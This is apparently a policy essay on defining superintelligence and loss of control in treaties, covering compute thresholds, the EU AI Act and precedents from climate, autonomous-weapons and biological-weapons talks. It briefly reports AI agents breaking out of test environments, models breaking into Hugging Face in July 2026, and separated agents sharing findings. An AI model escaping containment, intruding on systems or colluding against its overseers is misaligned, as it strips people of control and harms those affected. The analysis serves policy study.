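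The definitions based on power avoid that question but bring the danger back into the text. To prove that a system meets MIRI's definition, a state would have to show that the system could destroy humanity, which is at least as hard as showing that people have lost control of it. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, if a developer exceeds the agreement's training limits without authorisation, the parties must presume that the developer is aiming at superintelligence. The limits, rather than the definition, would therefore decide most disputes.

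The British definition does not require superhuman intelligence. An AI system that could run ransomware attacks on hospitals for months while evading the police might meet it. ControlAI uses much more demanding definitions elsewhere. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes superintelligence as "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". An earlier Sobel amendment, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers systems that can compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability", so a system would need all three abilities. The bill's less demanding definition is easier to apply in court, because judges know what police and armies do, but nobody knows how to measure the combined intelligence of humanity.

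The British formula would be awkward in a treaty because states differ greatly in strength. If the drafters replaced "the United Kingdom" with "any Party", a system that could paralyse the government of an island with 50,000 inhabitants would count as superintelligent everywhere, even if American or Chinese agencies could stop it easily. If they wrote "every Party" instead, the ban would not apply until a system could overcome the world's strongest armed forces, and by then nobody could enforce it.

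Both bills would require the government to seek an international ban. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the British one as a first step towards such an agreement. Neither looks likely to pass soon. The British government does not support Sobel's bill, though it is considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the American bill as unlikely to pass. If both did pass, British and American negotiators would have different legal instructions about what to ban.

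A treaty also needs to define when a ban ends. The Statement on Superintelligence, as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), asks that the prohibition stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". An appeal can leave readers to interpret these conditions, but if a treaty did the same, a government that wanted to resume development could commission a favourable survey of scientists, and one that wanted the ban to continue could cite the dissenters.

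### Capabilities as warning signs

Drafters can attach duties to abilities that would probably come before superintelligence. Under such a capability threshold, a duty applies once a system can do a specified task, such as breaking into a computer network without help.

ControlAI's draft names four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. It also restricts "precursor accelerants", the first of which is the automation of AI research. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where people merely carry out its instructions or their involvement otherwise falls short of "meaningful human direction or control". The draft's definition of the technology it regulates therefore still relies on the word "control".

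The draft's precursor skills cover some ordinary business. A bank's trading system may already direct financial assets with little human involvement. If its engineers set out to make it much better at earning money, they could be deliberately improving a precursor skill. The draft treats that as facilitating superintelligence, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The engineers could reasonably argue that a skill counts only if it signals proximity to superintelligence. Ministers could also exclude ordinary trading in the regulations that describe the skills in detail, but those regulations do not exist yet.

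The draft also leaves the size of the improvement to judgement. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill. Ministers may prescribe tests and thresholds, but the results are only evidence and never conclusive. This stops a company from training a model to score just below a threshold and then claiming to be safe. It also means that an honest company can't be certain where the legal limit is.

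The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Few people would object to including weapons design, but the deception criterion, read literally, covers a poker program that bluffs.

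Scientists have published comparable lists, which they call red lines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Beijing proposed five. Most are about what a system is able to do. For example, it should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The one on power-seeking is about conduct, because it would forbid any system to take actions to increase its power unduly. The difference matters to treaty drafters because a party breaks a rule about ability when a laboratory finishes training the system, but a rule about conduct only when the system acts. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal, asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. It offered examples but left governments to decide what the red lines should be.

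Capability thresholds are closer to the danger than computation is, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to use them. But they argue that nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. By the time a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, somebody can already steal it or lose control of it. Scher and colleagues therefore settle for computation as "an available proxy".

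### How the MIRI draft counts computation

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as a multiplication. The MIRI draft sets the following limits.

| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run below those bans | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, written approval from inspectors |
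| Any training run | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must stay in a declared and monitored facility |

Many existing models already exceed the top limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop developers from greatly improving them, because the weights of many are already public and nobody can recall them.

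For runs in the monitored band, a developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to all its training data and estimate the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the facility and approve in writing. The draft's technical body may pause a run that shows worrying behaviour. It may also authorise exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the top limit.

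The counting rule is meant to close an obvious loophole. Chips can process shorter numbers faster but less precisely. If an operation on short numbers counted as half an operation, a developer could fit twice as many into its allowance. The draft therefore uses either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard 16-bit length, whichever is higher.

The rule on chips supports the rule on training. An H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia that can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can therefore perform

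16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At full speed, an unmonitored cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years of continuous running to reach the top limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also counts chips in separate places as one cluster if they have fast connections or work on the same task, so a company can't avoid the rules by spreading its chips over several buildings.

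Even this precise text has gaps. The draft requires monitoring for clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and lets those of "less than 16" go unmonitored. It is unclear which rule applies to a cluster of exactly 16, which is two standard servers of eight chips each. Negotiators could easily fix that. Defining an AI chip is harder, and Scher and colleagues leave the details to an annex. They concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and others, which is why the draft relies on total computing capacity.

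The United States and China, the first two members of the Executive Council, hold most of the power to change the limits. The technical body proposes changes, and either country can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body may change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either country can block that approval.

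### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a compute threshold more cautiously. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing their models, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

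The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the developer may argue at the same time that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The developer must supply the evidence, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold misses, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, the quality of its training data, its test results and its number of users. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when algorithms or hardware improve. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments,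 can block the change by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for an extension.

A developer that passes the limit in the MIRI draft has no comparable right to show that its model is harmless. It would need an exception from the technical body, which either the United States or China could veto. The rules differ partly because passing the EU threshold leads to tests and paperwork, while passing the MIRI limit leads to a ban. But the EU approach also depends on an institution that can overrule both the threshold and the company. States that distrust each other may be unwilling to create one, and they would then have to accept that the threshold will misclassify some models.

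### How a fixed number erodes

The MIRI draft cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A limit on computation, like a limit on kilotons, prevents arguments about what a vaguer word means. But the comparison fails in another respect, because developers can do more every year with the same amount of computation, while a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1974.

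If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then a capability that now takes *C* operations to train will take

*C* / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. For a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, this gives:

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

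If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match a model that had just passed the EU's threshold when it took effect with about a ninth of the computation two years later. At a sixfold rate, the developer would need about a thirty-sixth. The MIRI draft sets its top limit at 100 times the level at which monitoring begins. A developer could train a model just over that limit in an unmonitored run after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate.

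Nobody knows precisely how fast the computation needed for a given performance is falling. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction a year, based on a study of language models by Ho and colleagues (2024). That study estimated that the computation needed halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction a year. At those rates, the 10²⁵ FLOP model would take between about 3.6 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. A sixfold rate is slightly outside that interval, but the interval covers only the initial training of models up to 2023, and later techniques could have changed the rate in either direction.

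Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar invention could make a treaty's threshold obsolete between two meetings of the parties.

Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict research as well as training, so that better algorithms don't make the number obsolete. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It also removes part of the advantage of using a number, because somebody has to judge whether a piece of mathematics "materially advances" towards superintelligence. They warn that without such restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous AI, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers.

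Because a fixed limit becomes more permissive each year, the veto in the MIRI draft matters more than it first appears. A state that wants looser limits can block every reduction and wait, without having to persuade others to raise them. Drafters could reverse this by making the limit fall automatically unless the parties agree to keep it ([How can one text combine general and precise wording?] covers amendment procedures). An automatic threefold reduction each year would be too strict if real progress were slower, but a government that objected would then have to negotiate.

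### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Distillation weakens a training threshold even without general improvements in algorithms. A developer has a large model produce a lot of text, such as worked solutions to problems, and trains a smaller model on it. The smaller model acquires some of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the computation, although it is usually weaker on problems unlike those it was trained on.

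Rough arithmetic shows how this affects the count. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about 6 operations per token per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and using a model takes about 2. Suppose a model with 10¹¹ parameters writes 10¹¹ tokens, and a developer trains a new model with 10¹⁰ parameters on them.

- Writing the text takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²² FLOP.
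- Training the new model takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Using a large model to generate training text for a smaller one doesn't do that, so on a literal reading only the 6 × 10²¹ FLOP used to train the smaller model are counted, and the developer needs no approval. The technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that wouldn't affect this run, because the list applies only above 10²² FLOP. A recital to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, which here comes to 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Neither method counts the computation somebody else used to train the large model, which may have been a thousand times greater.

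A training threshold does not cover the computation used when a model runs. A user can let a model reason for longer, have it try many answers and keep the best, or run many copies together. The large model in the example uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens about a problem. Writing 10 million tokens takes 10,000 times as much computation and may let the model solve problems that it otherwise could not, but its training total stays the same.

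Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. They describe reasoning models, which use more computation when they are run, as an early sign that large training runs may matter less in future. They focus on training because controlling use would be more invasive, and because they want to prevent dangerous models from being created. This works only if the treaty takes effect before those models are trained. Had the MIRI limits taken effect in June 2026, they would not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face a month later, because those models already existed.

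### Harmless systems above the line, dangerous ones below it

The best argument for a proxy is that a state can apply it before there is anything to fear. A developer knows roughly how much computation a run will take before starting it, and the chips are expensive, specialised and hard to hide in large numbers. If a company plans to use 10²⁵ FLOP where the treaty allows 10²⁴, the complaining state needs evidence of the plan and some arithmetic. It doesn't have to prove that the model would have been dangerous, that anyone meant harm or that superintelligence is possible at all. ([Can compliance with a general term be verified?] covers how inspectors could obtain the evidence.)

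The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues also cite as a precedent, bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so a complaining state has to show what the designers intended. That works tolerably for a weapon with a specific purpose. But a developer could create a superintelligence while honestly trying to build a better office assistant, and a ban that depended on the design purpose would not apply.

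The argument against proxies is that computation measures the effort of training a model rather than the danger it poses. A weather model could need more than 10²⁴ FLOP and threaten nobody, while a small model trained on dangerous biological data, or distilled from a much larger one, could be dangerous at less than 10²² FLOP. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also lead companies to put their best engineers to work on getting more capability out of 9 × 10²³, which would make the limit outdated sooner.

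False alarms are tolerable if the only duty is to send a notice, as with broad definitions of loss of control. The MIRI draft, however, bans projects that cross its threshold, and foreign governments could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, other measures to disrupt the project. Wrongly accusing a weather service of a violation would therefore be a serious matter.

Scher and colleagues accept many false alarms because they think a single miss could end in human extinction, and even a 10% chance of that would be unacceptable. A government that considers the risk much smaller would mostly see the harm done by false alarms. This is the main disagreement about proxies, and setting a numerical threshold can't settle it, because each side would choose a different number. The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence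 Ban* that the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin at 10²⁵. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets a cabinet secretary propose a new definition. At threefold improvement a year, the hundredfold gap between the lowest and highest of these thresholds equals a little over four years of progress.

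## What do states gain by leaving a term general?

A government that disagrees with every proposed threshold can still sign a text that names the danger without defining its limits. Supporters of general wording argue that it lets rival states sign the same text, still applies as technology changes, gives evaders no threshold to stay just below, and spares states from revealing what their systems can do.

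### The case for general wording

Rivals may need general wording because they fear different things. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, described these differences to the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg in late 2026. Civil society groups and many Western governments first treated AI as a human rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to discuss access to AI and its use in development. During the Compact negotiations, some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. They worried about a repeat of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons.

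If the negotiators had defined the danger of AI as loss of control, these countries could have concluded that being left behind didn't count as a danger. A phrase like "safe, secure and trustworthy" lets negotiators avoid choosing between the two. But Dwan also sees a new and growing consensus that governments need to discuss safety and risk management. If she is right, a definition that states couldn't agree on during those negotiations may be easier to agree on now.

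One argument for general terms is that technology changes, and drafters describe the machines they know. A list of dangerous AI systems written in 2018 might well have included face recognition and fake videos but missed software agents that break out of their test environments. The term "loss of control" would have covered those agents without an amendment, but only in principle, because someone would still have had to persuade the other parties that it applied.

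According to the argument about evasion, a developer facing a precise limit knows exactly how far it can go, whereas a cautious developer facing a vague one will stay well short of it. This effect depends on the penalty. Suppose a developer can choose any level of risky activity up to 14 and gains one unit for each level.

- If the treaty sets the limit at 10, going to 14 brings 4 extra units. The developer stops at 10 as long as it expects a penalty of more than 4.
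- If the wording is vague, the developer may think that a court could place the limit anywhere from 6 to 14, with equal probability. Level 6 is safe, and going to 14 brings 8 extra units but a certain penalty. The developer stops at 6 if the penalty is more than 8, and otherwise goes all the way to 14.

With a penalty of 10, the vague wording works better because it holds the developer at 6. With a penalty of 6, the precise limit still holds the developer at 10, while the vague wording has no effect. The penalty here is what the developer expects after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. Vague wording therefore deters evaders best where a court is likely to rule and impose heavy penalties, which is true of few international agreements.

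Secrecy matters most to the states with the strongest AI. To negotiate a threshold, a government has to work out which of its own systems would cross it, and its demands can reveal the answer. If a state insists on an exemption for models that find software flaws without help, its rivals will guess that it has such a model. General wording avoids these disclosures, but other states may need the hidden information to check that state's conduct ([Can compliance with a general term be verified?]).

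### Treaties as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract complete if it sets out what each party must do in every possible future. No real contract does this, and the working paper *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) gives three reasons. The parties can't think of every situation. Deciding what to do in each one takes time and money. And it may cost too much to describe each situation precisely enough for an outsider to verify whether it occurred.

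One argument for leaving "loss of control" general in a treaty is that negotiators can't foresee every case, and the cases they do foresee are hard to agree on and define. Few would have thought of agents that were supposed to work separately but shared their findings, as happened in July 2026. If they had, they would have had to decide whether that alone was a breach, and then describe "sharing findings" so that an inspector could recognise it in a log.

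Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, has tested ideas of this kind on a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of registered agreements. The 2009 version of the sample had 145 agreements, of which 71 were about economics, 25 about the environment, 24 about human rights and 25 about security. At least two trained coders read each one and answered more than 500 questions about its design. Precision requires judgement, so a third coder went through the whole set to check that the ratings were consistent. The scale has four levels:

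| Rating | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very precise | Italy–Australia tax convention, 1982 | Whole articles define the taxes and the tests of residence |
| Somewhat precise | Canada–Denmark agreement on the marine environment, 1983 | Clear duties, but subject to national laws |
| Somewhat vague | Convention on migrant workers, 1975 | Detailed guidance alongside phrases like "all necessary measures" |
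| Very vague | Genocide Convention, 1948 | Unclear which groups it protects and how states must prevent the crime |

Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) found the average agreement "somewhat precise", but precision varied widely by subject. Its chapter *(Im)precision and reservations* reports that only 2% of the economic agreements were somewhat or very vague, compared with almost 40% of those on human rights.

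Koremenos explains vague wording in human rights agreements by the problem that the states are trying to solve and by how many of them there are, and rejects the explanation that governments don't take these agreements seriously. In the 2009 sample, 67% of human rights agreements involved a distribution problem, meaning that the parties disagreed about which of several possible deals to choose, compared with 14% of economic agreements. A worldwide AI treaty would have many parties and a severe distribution problem, so under this theory we would expect vague wording. Vague wording isn't inevitable, though, since about 60% of the human rights agreements were not vague.

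These figures have two limits for anyone drafting an AI treaty. First, Koremenos excluded informal agreements and those too vague to offer even potentially objective criteria for judging performance, so most of the AI texts that governments have signed so far would not have qualified. Second, the data record what states chose, and a choice can be rational for a government without reducing the danger. For example, a minister who needs a signature before an election may benefit from a vague phrase even if it protects nobody.

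The theory of incomplete contracts also predicts that parties who leave terms open should be more willing to let a court or arbitrator settle disputes. To test this, Koremenos built two measures of how complete an agreement is, both based on its precision, length, annexes, references to other agreements and the complexity of the problem. Adding these up gave a correlation with delegated dispute settlement of −0.027, which is practically zero. Factor analysis, which looks for what the components have in common, gave −0.451, a fairly strong relationship in the predicted direction.

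Koremenos trusts the second result, and a plausible reason to do so is that the simple sum may give length too much weight. If it counts length in pages, going from 3 pages to 15 adds 12 points, while the whole precision scale can add only 3. Still, the finding depends on how one combines the components, so it deserves some caution. If it holds, existing AI declarations are unusual, because they leave their terms open and give nobody the authority to define them.

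In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, AI risk researcher David Manheim (2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks a widely endorsed norm or treaty on AI should lose more than they gained. He hopes that a future superintelligence would know of this agreement and enforce it, including against its own creators, and that the prospect would discourage them from cheating.

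The proposal does not define any danger. Manheim writes that it would not dictate rules, that companies and countries would still have to agree on them, and that deciding what they should be is "not at all simple". An agreement only to punish defection therefore postpones the problem of definition and may make it more pressing. If nobody has settled what loss of control means, two governments can each honestly regard the other as the defector, and a punishment larger than the gain from defecting makes a mistaken accusation more harmful. Manheim also acknowledges that a badly aligned system might disregard the agreement.

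### "Dangerous" climate change, from 1992 to 2025

The UN's 1992 climate convention is a well-known case of a treaty that named a danger without defining it. Article 2 aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by people. This should happen soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to be safe and for economic development to continue, but the article gives no temperature, concentration or date.

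More than 150 governments signed within days, including the United States, and the oil exporters Saudi Arabia and Kuwait joined in December 1994. A number would have been hard to agree on, because scientists could estimate how much the sea would rise but not how much was too much. A rise that is a nuisance in Norway can make an atoll uninhabitable. The number came later, and in stages:

| Year | Text | Status | What it added |
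|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Treaty | "Dangerous" interference, undefined |
| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | Political; the conference only took note of it | Warming should stay below 2°C |
| 2010 | Cancún decisions | Decisions of the parties | Made 2°C the shared goal |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | Treaty | Well below 2°C, and efforts towards 1.5°C |
| 2025 | International Court of Justice | Advisory opinion, not binding | 1.5°C is the parties' agreed primary goal |

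General treaty wording can take on a stricter meaning without an amendment. The Paris Agreement puts the 2°C warming limit first and 1.5°C second, but at later conferences in Glasgow and Dubai the parties adopted decisions focused on 1.5°C. The Court treated these decisions as a later agreement on what the treaty meant, which interpreters must consider under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Supporters of general wording can fairly argue that it gave the parties a stricter standard than they would have accepted at the start.

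What the 18 years between the convention and the Cancún decisions cost is difficult to say, but arithmetic gives a rough upper limit. From 1993 to 2010, people released about 490 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In 2021, the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, put the warming from each 1,000 billion tonnes at about 0.45°C. That makes

490 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.22°C.

An agreed number would have prevented only part of these emissions, perhaps a small part. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for rich countries without defining "dangerous", so states could write precise duties without the number. The United States never ratified the Protocol, mainly because of the expected cost and the lack of limits for developing countries. Emissions also kept rising after the parties agreed on a number in 2010.

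An early number could also have been wrong, and states might have spent years defending it. In 1996, European environment ministers proposed limiting warming to 2°C and paired that limit with a carbon dioxide concentration of 550 parts per million, which scientists later found was too high for that temperature.

The clearest drawback of leaving the climate goal general was that nobody could officially add up national pledges and compare the total with a shared target. The UN Environment Programme published its first report on the gap between pledges and temperature goals in 2010, as soon as there was a goal to compare them with. The delay was expensive but bearable, because climate change is gradual and can be measured even when diplomats disagree. A sudden loss of control of AI might leave the parties no time to work out what they had meant by a general term.

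### Autonomous weapons defined, with no duty to ban them

In the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), by contrast, states agreed on what the weapon is before they agreed on whether to make new law about it, and even that took more than a decade. Since 2014 they have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result.

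For years, delegations disagreed about whether they had to define the weapon before discussing rules. Defining it first meant arguing about machines that didn't exist yet, but without a definition, generals couldn't tell which of their weapons a rule would affect. The experts solved this with a "working characterization", a description good enough to negotiate with that nobody had to accept as final. They kept it in a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair revised between meetings.

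The description of autonomous weapons in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British campaign group Article 36, covered a weapon system that could select and engage a target after activation. In September 2025, delegations disagreed over whether to add the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Some feared that the addition would leave some weapons outside the description, because a weapon would then have to perform all three functions. For example, if a soldier identified a tank and a drone then chose the moment and fired, a lawyer could argue that the drone was not covered because it had not identified the target.

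Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how the chair put the word back and added a sentence to limit the problems it could cause. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, defines the weapon as a combination of arms and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if an operator set the parameters of the target, so a drone ordered to attack any tank in a certain valley is covered. A system that only destroys objects also counts, which makes a definition of "lethal" largely unnecessary, and the chair had by then removed one.

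The experts' last arguments, in September 2026, were about a system's purpose. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told them that the words "is capable of" governed the whole description, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A state therefore can't exclude a weapon from the description by saying it built the weapon for something else. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" meant one that people had picked themselves, such as a particular formation. If people pick only a category and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the description still covers the system.

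The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had called the draft characterization "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Nigeria, an observer, found the characterization clear, functional and technologically neutral.

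Rivals can agree on a fairly precise definition of a military technology, even one that several of them are building. The rules they attached to this definition were much less demanding. The December draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, but existing law already prohibits those. So that the text would not "merely restate" the law, the ICRC wanted it to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

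General wording can let states agree on a text while holding different views of what it requires. The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Russia and Austria both joined the consensus when the experts adopted their report, but they described human control differently shortly afterwards, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia praised human control and said that each state should decide its specific forms. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

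Türkiye recorded its interpretation before the adoption. It said the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. It added that one paragraph allowed autonomous functions within human-authorised limits, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is a small example of the secrecy problem, because a government that names the functions it wants to protect also reveals to its rivals which ones it values.

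### Why the weapons talks stalled

In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. On 21 November, the CCW parties agreed instead on two more years of work. Experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, gives the word as "elaborate" and the target as 2028.

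Almost all accounts of this outcome blame opposition to binding rules. Yeni Şafak names the United States and Russia, and Mother Jones adds Israel. Russia had said openly that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* blames large arms producers in general. None of them blames a missing definition, which would be hard to argue because the experts had agreed on one eleven weeks earlier.

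The evidence for earlier years is more mixed. When the previous review conference failed in 2021, Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* also put the military powers' opposition first, but added that it was unclear how far restrictions should reach because AI has both military and civilian uses. No source measures how much each factor contributed to the delay. The record shows at most that uncertainty about scope slowed the talks for a time, and that removing much of it did not produce a treaty.

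A state that opposes any binding rule can also prolong an argument about definitions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the experts' text at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a state sincerely doubts a word or is trying to run down the meeting time.

States may also have been able to agree on the definition partly because the text's legal form was left open. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no obligations, and said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It also called the characterization "descriptive". Governments can accept a more precise description when it has no legal consequences, much as they can accept a stronger duty when its terms are vague. The December draft expressly allowed the parties to modify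 the characterization later and to exclude certain types of system. If the experts recommend a binding protocol by 2028, some governments will probably ask for both options.

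## Can compliance with a general term be verified?

Experts in Geneva agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, but the definition did not help establish whether armies already use one. Burkhalter (2026) reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that in August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had used such a weapon. Media reports describe Ukrainian drones with AI on board, but an observer on the ground cannot tell whether a drone waits for a soldier's approval.

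Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether parties keep their obligations. It can fail because inspectors can't see the facts, as with the drones, or because they can see the facts but can't tell whether the treaty's term covers them. More access helps with the first problem and clearer wording with the second, but neither does much for the other. A government that calls a proposed treaty "unverifiable" may mean either problem.

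### The Biological Weapons Convention

Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is hard to verify. Article I bans germs and toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". This is a general purpose criterion, meaning that the ban depends on what the material is for. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and the Convention provides no inspectors.

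The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to check. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The programme broke Article I on any reading, so better wording would not have helped.

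After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq far wider access than any arms treaty allows. They still could not tell from the equipment at a plant called Al Hakam whether it made animal feed, as Iraq claimed, or biological weapons. The inspectors then learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals used roughly 200 kilograms a year, so this was about 200 years' supply. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. The unusually large imports had exposed the plant's purpose, but a more careful government would have bought less.

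Disputes over compliance can continue even when everyone knows the facts. In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. US officials called the work defensive. Critics replied that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention makes an exception for protective purposes in its ban on germs but not in its ban on delivery devices. Inspecting the laboratory could not have settled this dispute, because it was about what the treaty prohibits.

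From 1995 to 2001, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants, accept some randomly chosen visits, and allow investigations when another party accused them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence research and drug companies' commercial secrets. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed.

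The two American objections are compatible, because a visit can reveal how a company makes its vaccine without revealing whether a government also intends to make weapons. False alarms make verification harder still. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 declared laboratories are cheating, and that a visit raises suspicion at 80% of the cheats and 2% of the innocent ones. Inspectors would then suspect 4 guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. Supporters of the protocol could answer that a suspicious visit was only meant to lead to more questions, and that even a modest chance of discovery would make cheating riskier. The US decision also left the world with no visits, and it is hard to argue that this improved verification.

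The parties are trying again through a working group whose seven subjects include compliance and verification, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Delegations had made progress on a body to review science and technology but remained far apart on controlling transfers of biological materials.

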